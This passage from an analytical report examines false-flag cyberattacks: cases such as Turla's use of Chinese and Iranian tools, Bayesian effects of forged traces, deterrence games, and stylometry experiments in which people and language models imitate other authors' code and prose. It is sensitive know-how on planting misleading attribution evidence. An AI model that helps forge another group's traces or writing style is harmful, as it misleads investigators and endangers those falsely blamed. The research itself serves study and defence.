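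The most successful deception in the paper was in November 2012. Turla, a group that investigators widely regard as Russian, had broken into a European organisation. The organisation's staff became suspicious and called in an incident response team, which examined the computers but left them connected to the network. When Turla's operators realised they would soon be discovered, they installed Quarian, a fairly rare Chinese malware program that communicated with servers in Beijing. They then removed their own program and erased the traces of their activity.

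The responders found Quarian and assumed that a Chinese group had attacked their client. They spent many hours identifying the malware and following its servers, which had no connection with Turla. The paper doesn't say whether or when they learned the truth, or what evidence led Kaspersky to Turla, so outsiders had to take the story on trust when it appeared almost four years later. If the story is accurate, Turla fooled professional investigators with a genuine Chinese program that contained no forged details. Signs of the deception would have been in the earlier history of the intrusion, which Turla's operators had deleted.

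Cloud Atlas may have aimed a similar false flag at researchers. When researchers ran its malware to see what it would download next, several received an unrelated program that resembled Chinese malware and pointed to an inactive server. Kaspersky believed the attackers had recognised the researchers' computers and sent them a fake. A company that relied on its own test machines might be misled by this kind of false flag, and could not detect it by investigating only real victims, because it would never appear on their machines.

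### Activists who appear from nowhere

Some attackers leave a false claim of responsibility along with the technical evidence. On 24 December 2014, a group calling itself CyberCaliphate took over an American newspaper's mobile app and used it to send ISIS propaganda. In January 2015, it seized the Twitter and YouTube accounts of the US military's Central Command. In April, it attacked the French broadcaster TV5Monde, stopping broadcasts and taking over its social media accounts. The Cipher Brief reports that the intruders also destroyed internet-connected equipment there.

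ISIS was a plausible culprit, and people speculating about the attack at first accepted the claim. Then FireEye noticed that the website where the attackers published stolen TV5Monde data had an IP address in a block that the Russian-speaking group Sofacy had used before. Other researchers linked the registration details of CyberCaliphate's web domain to known Sofacy domains. By June 2015, about two months after the attack and less than six months after the persona first appeared, the press was reporting that Russia was to blame. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade thought that CyberCaliphate could have remained a useful front without a few small errors.

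They also gave weight to the group's lack of history. Real activist groups usually carry out smaller attacks and argue in public before they attack a target like Central Command, but CyberCaliphate had no such record before December 2014. The groups that Lazarus invented to hide behind also lacked a history, including the "Guardians of Peace", who claimed the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. These groups vanished after each attack, leaving investigators nobody to trace or question, and attention soon turned to North Korea. A missing history is a fair reason for suspicion, although every genuine group is new at some point, but it is poor evidence for any particular culprit.

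The Yemen Cyber Army may be a case in which the deception lasted. It appeared in spring 2015, supported Yemen's Houthi movement, and published thousands of messages stolen from the Saudi foreign ministry. Many researchers thought that Iran was behind it. The two Kaspersky authors suspected Sofacy, partly because the Yemen Cyber Army used the same hosting and domain services as Sofacy and an IP address in a range that Sofacy favoured. Sofacy had also attacked the Saudi embassy in Ukraine in February 2015. The authors admitted that they had no solid proof and that Sofacy might have been helping an Iranian group. The hosting evidence is as weak as the similar link to Sofacy in the Olympic case, but if the authors were right, many researchers were still blaming the wrong country when the paper was written.

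### Turla and the Iranian servers

In October 2019 British and American agencies reported that Turla had broken into the systems of Iranian hackers and used their tools and servers for its own spying (NCSC, *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims*, 2019; NSA, *Turla Group Exploits Iranian APT To Expand Coverage Of Victims*, 2019). Turla copied files from the Iranians' computers, including passwords, lists of their current victims, and a record of what the operators had typed. It also took the code it needed to build its own versions of two of their programs, Neuron and Nautilus.

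Turla tried the Iranian programs on organisations it had already infected with its own malware, and then installed them on new victims. In other cases, the Iranians had broken in first and Turla took over their access. Turla also searched the internet for hidden entry points that the Iranians had left on other people's servers. A log from one victim recorded a search of more than 3,500 addresses.

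Turla successfully broke into systems in at least 20 countries over 18 months, according to British officials cited by Radio Farda. NCSC's press announcement, *UK and US intelligence exposes Turla group attack*, refers to attacks against more than 35 countries, but the advisory itself gives at least 35 as the number of countries where Turla searched for entry points.

The announcement adds that the attacks would have looked Iranian to the victims. Officials and some outside observers disagreed about whether Turla had wanted this. Silicon UK's *Russian Cyber-Spies ‘Hijacked Iranian Attack Infrastructure’* reports that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, thought the hackers had taken an opportunity and were not deliberately trying to frame anyone. Yet in the official announcement he warned attackers who "seek to mask their identity". The Council on Foreign Relations, an American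 think tank, lists the case in its tracker of cyber operations as Turla "masquerading as Iran" and groups it with earlier Russian false flags. Moscow rejected the story. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Dismisses Russian Reports Group Hijacked Iranian Spying Operation* (2019) quotes it calling the press coverage an "unsavory interpretation" of the agencies' report.

The best public evidence on Turla's intentions comes from one victim in the Middle East. Symantec had described the case four months earlier in *Waterbug* (2019), whose title is the company's name for Turla. An Iranian group, which Symantec calls Crambus and others call OilRig, had been inside the victim's network since at least November 2017. Turla's first known tool appeared there on 11 January 2018. The next day, somebody used a Crambus server to download a password stealer to the same computer. Symantec attributed the password stealer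 to Turla because it was a heavily altered version of a public program, as Turla's tools often were, and because it had otherwise appeared only in a 2017 attack by Turla.

On the same day, Turla's tools also reached two more computers in that network, one of which Crambus had never infected, with no sign that Crambus servers were involved. Turla later communicated with other machines there through its own known servers. An attacker who wanted Iran to take the blame would have been unlikely to leave so many of its own tools and servers alongside the Iranian ones, an objection to the false-flag theory that Symantec itself raised.

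The timing suggests that Turla needed a way in and found that Crambus already had one, but Symantec could not see how Turla had first entered the network. Symantec also thought that Turla might have come across the Crambus intrusion while preparing its own and used it to cause confusion. On computers that Crambus had not infected, Turla installed an administration program that Crambus was known to use, which is weak evidence for this second explanation. But the program is a legitimate product, and Turla may have wanted it for ordinary reasons.

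The later advisory seems to weaken one part of Symantec's reasoning. Symantec concluded that only Turla used a certain method of packing programs, because it had found the method in a password stealer and in the installer for Neuron, a tool it took to be Turla's own. The British and American agencies then judged that Neuron was very likely Iranian, which would mean Symantec had identified Turla partly by a tool Turla had stolen. This does not overturn the attribution, since Turla could build and package Neuron itself after stealing the code, and the NCSC cited Symantec's case with approval.

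The NCSC's earlier advisories were also incomplete. In November 2017 it described Neuron and Nautilus as tools that Turla used, but it didn't report that they had come from Iran until almost two years later. The tools were therefore publicly linked to Turla from the start, and the lasting uncertainty was about who had made them.

The theft seems to have been mainly a way to gather more intelligence, with the appearance of Iranian involvement a welcome side effect. It could still have misled investigators. A company that found Neuron on its network and blamed Iran might have been partly right, if Iranian hackers had installed it before Turla took over. To find Turla as well, the company would have had to examine who was connecting to the program, which is harder than identifying the program.

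### Working hours

No attacker in these cases is confirmed to have faked their working hours. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade give no example of anyone changing a program's compilation time to imitate another group's working day.

Attackers do alter the dates on files, but usually to hide malicious files rather than to imitate another group. They often copy the dates of neighbouring files, according to MITRE's *Indicator Removal*, an entry in the ATT&CK catalogue. Mandiant lists this technique among those of UNC215, the group that left the Farsi text. In its discussion of false flags, Mandiant mentions language, file paths and Iranian tools, but does not accuse the group of faking an Iranian timetable.

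Forgers may not bother to fake their working hours because analysts give those hours little weight. Some may also have faked them well enough to escape notice. Any Russian reader can spot bad Russian, but investigators would need outside evidence to detect false hours that are consistent, because they contain no visible mistake.

### Machine translation and AI models

Investigators thought that Lazarus and UNC215 had each used automatic translation, so both may have relied on an early form of AI assistance. In both cases, mistakes in the text made the deception less convincing. A current language model would probably make fewer such mistakes, so investigators could lose this clue.

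No attacker in these cases is known to have used a language model to frame another group. This is unsurprising, since the most recent case, UNC215, became public more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The view that AI will make false flags more convincing is therefore a prediction, based partly on how clumsy these older attempts were. The cases also do not rule out that an attacker has used a language model this way since.

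Evidence that attackers use AI models does not show that they use them to frame other groups. Someone who asks a model to write malware or translate an email may not care who gets the blame. Even Russian comments in code written by a model would be ambiguous, since they might come from the user's own language, text the model had copied, or an instruction to sound Russian. To document framing, a report would need more direct evidence of the attacker's intent, such as a request to imitate a particular group, along with signs that the attacker used the result.

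How much a model could have helped depends on what went wrong in each case. Better Farsi would have removed one objection to the theory that UNC215 was Iranian, but Mandiant would still have had the group's reused servers and Chinese espionage programs as evidence. The Duqu developers needed only a name from a public indictment. TigerMilk's attackers needed a secret signing key, and Turla needed access to the Iranians' computers. A model might have written convincing posts for CyberCaliphate, but it could not have given the group accounts created years before the attack.

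### The false flags that worked

A false flag that fools everyone is recorded as the framed group's attack, so most of the known cases are ones that eventually failed. They therefore cannot show how often the technique works.

Suppose attackers carry out ten false flags and investigators expose three. The public record would then contain three known false flags and seven attacks wrongly attributed to the framed groups. A researcher who studied only the known false flags would find that investigators had exposed every one, even though seven had worked. The researcher would find the same thing if investigators had exposed nine of the ten.

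The same problem makes it hard to tell which traces attackers forge most often. Translation errors may be prominent in the known cases because attackers often plant foreign words, or because bad translations are easy to catch. Forged working hours may be absent from those cases because they are rare, or because they are hard to detect. Collecting more exposed cases of the same kind would not show which explanations are right.

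Investigators also see different parts of an operation. A security company may have only the malware, while an internet provider has only the network traffic. In Turla's 2012 deception, the responders found Quarian, but Kaspersky somehow knew what had been there before it. Without that knowledge, the incident would presumably still be recorded as Chinese espionage. It is one of the few cases in which a deception fooled the initial responders and still became public.

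Some of the supposed false flags may also be accidents, such as the Chinese words in the cryptocurrency campaign or the "/Iran/" folders. Counting them would make attackers look more deceptive and less competent than they are. A few real false flags may have been meant to fail. Tim Maurer suggests, in The Cipher Brief's *How Spy Agency Hackers Pose as Anybody*, that a state might use one to signal a rival that can identify the true source when most others cannot. Everyone who learned the source later would see the deliberate signal as a mistake.

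Commenting on the UNC215 case, John Hultquist, who led threat intelligence at Mandiant, told CyberScoop that "there may come a day when these things fool us". A false flag may already have fooled investigators without anyone noticing.

Finding a successful false flag takes evidence that the forger does not control, such as an informant, an intercepted conversation or documents stolen from the attackers. AI companies may be another source of such evidence. An attacker who uses a model on a company's servers has to send the company a request for the forged text, and the company may be able to connect that request with an attack that everybody else has attributed to the framed group. It could not do this if the attacker ran a downloaded model on a private computer, so the cases found this way would again be a biased sample, weighted towards attackers who were careless about which model they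 used.

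## How a forged trace changes a conclusion, and who gains from AI help

An investigator who finds a trace can use Bayes' rule to work out how much it should change their mind. They multiply the odds before the discovery by the trace's likelihood ratio to get the new odds. If someone is able to forge the trace, its likelihood ratio changes in every case where it turns up, including those where nobody has forged anything.

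### One trace

In an invented case, an investigator who has not yet looked at the malware puts the odds that group A carried out the attack at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The investigator then finds a trace in the malware that appears in 50% of A's attacks and 2% of other attackers'. The likelihood ratio is 50 divided by 2, or 25. Multiplying the original odds by 25 gives 25 to 4, so the probability that A was responsible rises to 86%.

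Now suppose that 10% of the other attackers would forge this trace and always succeed. The remaining 90% still leave it by coincidence 2% of the time, which adds 1.8 percentage points to the 10%. The trace then appears in 11.8% of other attackers' attacks, the likelihood ratio drops to about 4.2, and belief that A was responsible reaches only 51%.

The investigator has to make this correction even when A is guilty and the trace is genuine, because a genuine trace and a perfect forgery look the same. Easy forgery therefore weakens real evidence too, which benefits A even if it has no connection to the forgers. If 49% of the other attackers would forge the trace, it would be about as common in their attacks as in A's, and finding it would not help the investigator decide whether A was responsible.

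A rarer trace does not solve the problem. Even if the trace never appeared by coincidence, belief that A was responsible would still rise only to 56%, because forgers would put the trace in 10% of other attackers' attacks. The Rich header in Olympic Destroyer was rare enough to make coincidence very unlikely, but its rarity did not make forgery any less likely.

The conclusion also depends on how strongly the investigator suspected the group beforehand, which is why forgers tend to frame groups that are already under suspicion. With the same 10% of forgers, an investigator who began 50% sure that the group was responsible would end 81% sure, while one who began at 5% would end at 18%.

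Nobody knows what share of attackers are forgers. Maurer (2017), in *When States Pretend to Be Terrorists or Hacktivists in Cyberspace*, says there is no comprehensive picture of how common false flags are. AI help could raise the share by making forgery easy enough for more attackers to try.

### Several traces and one forger

Suppose the malware contains three traces like the first, each found in half of A's attacks and 2% of other attackers'. If they are independent, the investigator can multiply the odds that A did it by 25 three times, and belief in A passes 99.9%. But a forger who plants one trace may well plant all three. If 10% of other attackers would do that, all three appear in just over 10% of their attacks. A leaves all three in only one attack in eight, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.25 and belief in A is 24%, which makes three matches weaker evidence against A than one.

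This fall depends on A leaving each trace independently. Real groups often don't, because several traces may come from the same toolkit. If A left either all three traces or none, belief would be 56%. The extra matches would rule out coincidence but not a forger.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) proved a similar result for police line-ups. It assumed that 1% of line-ups are flawed in a way that makes each witness pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If the probability of guilt starts at 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can then raise it to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 were flawed, ten unanimous witnesses would be weaker evidence of guilt than three.

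A forgery is like the faulty line-up in that one hidden cause produces all the agreement. A faulty line-up is not evidence for or against guilt, so the probability in that example moves back towards 50%. But a forgery usually means that somebody else carried out the attack, so the probability that the framed group did it can fall much further.

Each matching trace therefore adds its full weight to an attribution only if no single forger could have planted them all. Comparing attacks over time is one way to look for such evidence. *ARCANE* (2026) proposes a Bayesian system that bases its confidence on consistency across many campaigns and gives older evidence less weight. An impostor would have to keep up the disguise from one attack to the next, but one who managed it would make the false attribution more credible each time.

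### Why one contradiction can outweigh several matches

Matches do little to distinguish A from a good imitation of A, because both have them, but a contradiction can tell them apart. After the single trace in the example, the investigator believes there is about a 51% chance that A did it, a 41% chance that someone forged the trace, and a 7% chance of coincidence. Suppose the investigator then finds mistakes in the malware's comments that no native speaker would make. If such a contradiction appears in 20% of forgeries but only 0.5% of other attacks, the estimated chance that A did it drops from 51% to 3%.

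That figure is only as reliable as the 0.5% rate. If attacks without any forgery contained such mistakes 5% of the time, belief in A would be 23%. To use a contradiction well, investigators need to know how often the suspected group's real attacks contain such mistakes, and outsiders rarely have enough of those attacks to examine.

AI help could remove contradictions from forged evidence. If it cut the share of forgeries with a contradiction from 20% to 2%, investigators would lose nine in ten of these chances to expose a forger.

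Some evidence suggests that deception also confuses automated attribution. Capture-the-flag contests, in which teams of hackers attack one another, provide data where the culprit is known. *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises* (2015) used machine learning to identify the attacking team in traffic from a 2013 contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention, and found that deceptive activity accounted for most of the errors. *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (2016) reports better results from a system that first uses arguments for and against each team to shorten the list of suspects. Unlike in a contest, where the list of teams is fixed, a real investigator's list of suspects may not include the culprit.

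### When a defender retaliates

The figures so far are based on a fixed share of forgers, but attackers choose what to do partly by guessing whom the victim will blame. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a game with several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker at a time gets the chance to strike, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then receives a signal, which stands for all the evidence about where an attack came from, and decides whether to retaliate. The signal can lead the defender to miss an attack, see one that never happened, or suspect the wrong attacker.

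The defender gains by punishing the culprit and loses by punishing an innocent party. In one of their examples, the sizes of that gain and loss lead the defender to retaliate only when it is more than 75% sure who the culprit is. A defender with that threshold would act on the 86% in the invented case above but not on the 51%. A forger, or even the possibility of one, could therefore prevent retaliation without persuading anyone that the framed group was guilty.

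Baliga and colleagues' main result is that attackers can "hide behind" one another. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any attack and suspects the others less. The others then face less retaliation, so they attack more too. Baliga and colleagues see this in the Olympic case, where North Korea's record of hacking made an attack less risky for Russia.

They also show that better detection can make things worse if it creates more confusion about who is responsible. In an example with Iran as the defender, Israel takes 80% of its chances to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. Iran misses some Israeli attacks, but it can usually tell the two countries apart. Iran then improves its detection and catches every Israeli attack, but a third of them look Saudi. Its confidence falls from 100% to 50% when the evidence points to Saudi Arabia, and from 76% to 67%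 when it points to Israel. Both are now below the 75% Iran needs to retaliate, so it never does, and both countries attack at every opportunity. Forgery that made one country's attacks look like another's could have the same effect, though nobody forges anything in this example.

A perfectly reliable clue can encourage attacks even though it makes attribution more accurate in any single case. Suppose the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. An attack that comes from a North Korean server but lacks the snippet now looks less North Korean than before, so the United States hesitates to respond, which makes such an attack safer for North Korea. In the worked example, where the only alternative is a false alarm, North Korea's rate of attack rises from 25% to 33%.

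Baliga and colleagues then let one attacker imitate the others. Other things being equal, it more often imitates attackers that are aggressive, easy to detect, easy to identify or easy to copy. An easily identified group makes a good disguise because evidence pointing to it is usually right, so the defender trusts that evidence and an impostor can exploit that trust.

AI help would make groups easier to copy, probably especially those with long public records. The game also limits what the impostor gains, because the defender knows how often the impostor copies each group and discounts the evidence accordingly. Real investigators don't know this. If forgery suddenly became easier, they might trust a trace for years after it had lost most of its value, and false flags would work best in that period.

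The framed group can also benefit. Other attackers are known to use computers in China, so Chinese hackers can plausibly deny attacks they carried out. Baliga and colleagues think worry about false flags helps explain why the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for attacks traced to China. If AI made forgery easier, more guilty groups could claim they had been framed, without using AI themselves.

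### When a victim says who did it

Persuading a victim may still achieve nothing if the victim prefers to keep quiet. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) analyses a game in which one player may attack and the other may then blame the attacker. The attacker may or may not be vulnerable to blame, meaning that exposure or a counterattack would hurt it, and the victim may or may not know which is the case.

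A victim that knows the attacker is vulnerable always blames it. A victim that knows the attacker is not vulnerable blames it only when staying silent would be worse than making an accusation that has no effect. Syria probably knew that Israel had bombed its nuclear facility but did not accuse it, which Edwards and colleagues explain as a rational choice. They conclude that better attribution alone often fails to deter attacks, and that peace is stable only if both sides are vulnerable.

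A victim that does not know whether blame can hurt the suspect has to estimate the probability that it can. The victim blames the suspect if that estimate exceeds (C − n) / (g + C), where C is the loss from blaming a suspect that blame cannot hurt, n is the loss from saying nothing, and g is the gain from blaming a suspect that blame can hurt. With invented values of 3 for C and 1 for both n and g, the victim needs to be more than 50% sure that blame can hurt the suspect. If public anger raises n to 2, the threshold falls to 25%. A forger could therefore gain more from an attack that causes an outcry than from a more convincing disguise.

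Edwards and colleagues leave out victims who knowingly blame an innocent party, but they consider a third party that starts a conflict. A victim that wrongly believes its rival attacked may blame the rival, which may then have reason to attack. They assume this mistaken belief, so their game does not show how good a forgery would have to be to create it.

### What AI could supply

Security companies expect AI to make false flags easier, though they have given opinions rather than measurements. In IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution*, Joe Saunders, head of RunSafe Security, says sophisticated false flags used to take considerable expertise and resources, and that AI can help attackers imitate others' style, language and choice of infrastructure. Sherrod DeGrippo of Palo Alto Networks says only that attribution may be getting slightly harder.

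A forger needs to know the habits of the group being framed, and an AI model could shorten the work of learning them from years of public reports. It could not supply habits that investigators have recorded only in private case notes. Those unpublished details are valuable evidence because few outsiders could forge them.

AI would probably help most with language. Fluent text would avoid the translation errors of earlier false flags, but it would add little evidence that a particular group was responsible, because any fluent speaker could have written it.

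It is harder to judge how much AI would help a forger keep the traces consistent. An AI model could flag planned evidence that points to two different countries, a conflict that a hurried forger might miss. But it could do little about the choice of victims, which depends on what the forger wants from the attack.

A model that only writes text cannot supply secret access or real infrastructure. An AI system that can break into networks might steal them, but that would be help with hacking, which a test should measure separately from help with deception.

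Recognising AI-written text in an attack may not expose a forger, since the framed group might also use AI. Identifying the model that wrote the text would not identify the attacker either. Even identifying the model can be impossible: Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024), in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, prove that under some conditions nobody can tell from the text alone which AI model produced it.

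### States and criminals

A sceptic could object that AI help hardly matters, because the states capable of a serious false flag don't need it and no one else has a motive. The point about capable states has some merit. Maurer points out that such a state could employ hackers who know another language and keyboard, have them work during another country's office hours, and obtain malware by spying on the state that made it. AI would replace staff that the state could have hired anyway, and the state often already has what AI cannot supply.

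But states do not always use the people they could hire, as the clumsy translations by Lazarus and UNC215 suggest. Perhaps those groups did not think the disguise was worth a good translator. AI would make a decent attempt easy enough to become routine. As the first invented example shows, a trace loses value as evidence if more attackers forge it, even if no individual forgery gets better.

The second half of the objection fits most criminals. A gang that wants money usually needs only to hide, and its victim may care more about restoring its systems than about who broke in. Pretending to be a foreign government could also bring in national intelligence services, which are much better than a private company at finding the real culprit. A gang might still frame a rival, or pose as people the police cannot arrest in the hope that they will drop the case.

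Criminals may nevertheless gain the most skill from AI. A gang with no Farsi speaker and no knowledge of Iranian hackers starts much further behind than a state service. It can already buy other people's malware on the underground market, so language and background knowledge may be what it lacks. An experiment with unskilled participants could therefore find a large uplift among the people with the least reason to use that skill.

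### A third party that wants a conflict

The objection fails for an attacker that wants two other parties to fight. Hiding is not enough for this attacker, because the false accusation is the purpose of the operation.

Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, use a game to study when an outsider can push two sides into a confrontation. Some players always act peacefully or always aggressively, but moderates respond to what they expect from the other side. The outsider, an extremist, sends both sides a public message. A hawkish extremist can make conflict more likely if each side answers aggression with aggression, but cannot manipulate them with a hawkish message if each side backs down when it expects the other to be tough. Their example, quoted in Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace*, is the 2008 terrorist attack in Mumbai, which raised tensions when Pakistan's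 president wanted better relations with India.

Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017) tried a similar game with people in a laboratory. A hawkish message from a third party made the players more likely to act aggressively, and the third party's incentives made little difference to their response. This suggests that people may not discount a provocation as much as they should, though the players were not governments with intelligence services. A false flag also differs from an open message because the two sides don't know that a third party is involved, which could make it more effective. But the deception has to survive any investigation the victim carries out before responding.

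Such an attacker can choose a victim that is bad at investigating. According to Maurer, very few states can attribute cyberattacks with high confidence, so a regional rivalry between two less capable states may be easier to inflame than one involving the United States. AI could help a small organisation with the language and background research. The organisation would still need access to a target important enough to provoke a response, and the victim would need some reason to believe its rival would attack that target.

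Formal accusations can take years, as they did after the Olympic attack, and the delay gives analysts time to expose a forgery. A crisis can shorten that time. In 1998, three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into US military computers while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. US investigators traced the intrusions to Abu Dhabi and at first blamed Iraq. Baliga and colleagues recount that Washington even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi.

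## Experiments on imitating another author's code and writing

In an experiment, researchers know who wrote every sample, so they can count the forgeries that succeed. In real attacks, nobody can be sure how many forgeries have gone unnoticed. Most of the relevant experiments come from stylometry, which identifies authors by their writing or coding habits.

Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, give the *Federalist Papers* as the classic example of identifying authors by their writing style. These 85 anonymous essays urged New Yorkers to ratify the American Constitution, and historians disputed who had written twelve of them. Researchers compared the disputed essays with each candidate's known writing, at first by word length and later by vocabulary, sentence structure and the frequency of very common words. Most concluded that James Madison wrote them.

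Researchers now usually train a classifier, a program that learns from samples by known authors and then picks the most likely author of a new sample. A classifier for computer code uses features such as variable names and code structure.

### Evasion and imitation

A writer can defeat stylometry by evasion, where the analyst fails to name the true author, or by imitation, where the analyst names someone the writer chose. Only imitation resembles a false flag. With the same texts and the same judge, imitation can't succeed more often than evasion, because every successful imitation also hides the true author. For example, if a classifier picked at random among five authors, a writer would escape recognition 80% of the time but pass for a chosen other person only 20% of the time.

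Imitation is also harder because the forger has to understand a habit as well as notice it. In 2012 Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists detected the imitation because he used them for a different grammatical function than she did. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes this and other murder cases in which the killer's messages fooled some recipients for a while but not the linguists who analysed them.

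### Amateurs imitating a novelist

Brennan and colleagues recruited 45 people online who were not professional writers and knew nothing about stylometry. Each supplied about 6,500 words of their formal writing, such as essays and reports. They then wrote one passage in which they tried to hide their style and another in which they imitated Cormac McCarthy, after reading 2,500 words of his novel *The Road*. The whole task took about an hour on average.

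Three classifiers were tested on the passages, and their accuracy on the evasion passages fell to roughly the level of guessing. They classified the imitations as McCarthy's work up to 67% of the time, depending on the classifier. The classifier that used the most features (557) was generally about half as likely as the other two to make this mistake. *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques*, by Brennan and Greenstadt, had reported success rates of 68% to 91% in an earlier, smaller experiment.

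These figures probably overstate how well the amateurs copied McCarthy's style. His novel was the only fiction in the classifiers' training samples, and the participants had to describe their day in the third person. Their stories may have looked more like *The Road* than like a college essay, regardless of style. A forger who frames one hacking group among several similar ones would not have this advantage.

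The researchers also ran text through translation services into German or Japanese and back into English. The best classifier identified the writer of 84.5% of the original passages, and of 75% after the text had gone through both languages. The translations often changed the meaning but left much of the writer's style intact. Those services are more than a decade old, so a modern language model might give a different result.

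### Programmers forging one another's code

Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno (2018), in *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style*, ran a similar experiment with code. They used entries from Google Code Jam, a contest in which many people write programs to solve the same problems. Their 28 volunteers, mostly professional programmers and students, had no training in forgery. Each studied code by two contestants, then altered a program by one to look like the other's.

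The volunteers' first attempts were classified as the chosen contestant's work 61% of the time. The volunteers could then test their attempts against the classifier and revise them, which raised the rate to 70%. The final attempts hid the original author 80% of the time. Most volunteers changed only surface features and kept the original method of solving the problem.

Simko and colleagues then gave the forgeries to 21 other people, most of them students, who had studied the target's genuine code. Each judged twelve programs, four of which were forgeries, without knowing that the study involved forgery. The forgeries fooled them 57% of the time, but they were right about 93% of the genuine programs. They then judged the same programs again after a warning that some might be forged. The forgeries now fooled them only 24% of the time, but their accuracy on genuine programs fell to 76%.

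The warning made participants more suspicious but no more accurate overall. A third of the programs were forgeries, and participants were wrong about 24% of the time both before and after the warning. If only one program in twenty had been a forgery, the same error rates on forged and genuine programs would have given about 10% errors overall without a warning and 24% with one. A warning could still be worthwhile if accusing an innocent group is much worse than doubting a genuine trace.

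In the last task, participants saw a genuine program beside a forgery that solved the same problem, and they identified the forgery no better than chance. Some forgeries fooled every version of the classifier but none of the people, while others fooled people but not the classifier. An experiment that tests forgeries only against a classifier therefore cannot show whether they would fool a person.

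### Automated imitation of code

Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) then automated the forgery in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*. Their program made small changes to code while keeping its output the same. They tested it on two classifiers that could identify which of 204 Code Jam contestants had written a piece of code, with about 90% and 88% accuracy.

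The program hid the true author in 99% of cases. To test imitation, the researchers tried to make code by each of 20 contestants pass for the work of each of the others. This succeeded 77% of the time against one classifier and 81% against the other, usually with changes to no more than ten lines in programs that averaged 74 lines. Some contestants were harder to imitate than others. Quiring and colleagues concluded that such classifiers were dangerous to use in real cases because anyone could abuse them to produce false accusations.

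The program reached those rates by checking its changes against the classifier it was meant to fool, which an attacker usually could not do with an investigator's private tools. When it checked them against a substitute classifier instead, imitation succeeded 52% of the time. This test is closer to what a real forger faces, but still easier, because the substitute was trained on other code by the same contestants. A real forger may have no samples from some of the groups that investigators are considering.

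Quiring and colleagues also asked 15 people, including five professional computer scientists, to say which programs had been altered. The participants were right 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But each program came from a different contestant, so they had no sample of the target's style to compare it with. The result suggests that the altered code looked like something a person might write, but it cannot show whether anyone would have blamed the target.

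### Copied attacks in a hacking contest

Data from the 2013 DEF CON contest, in which 20 teams attacked one another, are closer to real hacking. *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises* reports that the best classifier identified the right team 37% of the time, compared with about 5% for guessing. Adjusting its training data raised this to 42%. The argument-based system in *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* reached 62%.

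In this research, an attack counted as "deceptive" if several teams had used the same attack code against the same target. Teams that spotted a successful attack could reuse it within minutes, but the contest rewarded them for capturing data, not for getting another team blamed. The resulting confusion resembles Turla's use of Iranian tools more than a deliberate attempt to frame someone.

Repeated attacks by teams that had copied the code made up almost 90% of all attacks, so the finding that deception caused most of the classifier's errors is also less striking than it sounds. When the researchers removed the copies from the training data, accuracy fell to 34%, so the pattern of who copied what contained some information about the attacker.

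### Language models imitating a person's prose

Zeng and Nini tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o could imitate ordinary people's writing well enough to pass a forensic examination. They gave it samples of a target's writing and asked it to rewrite somebody else's text in that style. The targets came from collections of emails by 76 people, text messages by 46 and tweets by 60. The researchers tried four kinds of instruction, from a single sentence to a detailed role for the model to play.

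Six computer methods then compared each imitation with the target's genuine writing and expressed the result as a likelihood ratio. An imitation succeeded if the ratio favoured the target as the author. GPT-4o's imitations did not get past these methods, and some methods rejected them more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. Zeng and Nini traced this partly to the model's more varied and less predictable choice of words. However, the model rewrote only one source text for each type of writing, so some of the results may depend on those three texts.

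*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six more recent models: two versions of OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek 3.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro. The models imitated 100 Amazon product reviewers. A program converted each text into a list of numbers representing its style, then measured the distance between lists. On average, two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. An imitation counted as a success if it was within about 0.26 of the target's own writing.

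This was difficult for most of the models, even though the researchers had chosen reviewers with an unusually consistent style, which turned out to be easier to imitate. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but it had copied whole sentences and phrases from the samples, far more than people repeat themselves from one review to the next. A judge that measures only style would reward this copying, but an investigator who searched for the copied sentences would find their source.

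More elaborate methods have done better. *Masks and Mimicry* (2025) used freely available models to attack a system that checks authorship. According to Gupta and Ishihara, the attack's success rates reached 92% for evasion and 78% for imitation. These are the best results from a deliberate attack on such a system. The other two studies tested what a person with little expertise might do with a chatbot, and neither trained a model further on the target's writing. Zeng and Nini thought such training would take considerable data and resources, which a state trying to frame a particular group might have.

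Gupta and Ishihara describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which four models imitated people's writing better in news articles and emails than in blogs and forum posts. Comments in malware and messages between hackers are probably more like forum posts, and they are often too short to show much style.

People may be easier to fool than software. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Herbold and colleagues (2024) and Shi and colleagues (2025) in which readers failed to detect a model's imitation. An imitation that fools readers can still fail against forensic software, since a reader may notice a few familiar phrases while a program counts hundreds of small habits.

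These results don't show that people imitate better than AI models. Brennan's amateurs reached 67% and GPT-4o failed, but the amateurs imitated a famous novelist with an unusual style, and different software judged their imitations. None of these experiments had the comparison group needed to measure uplift.

### Language models and a programmer's style

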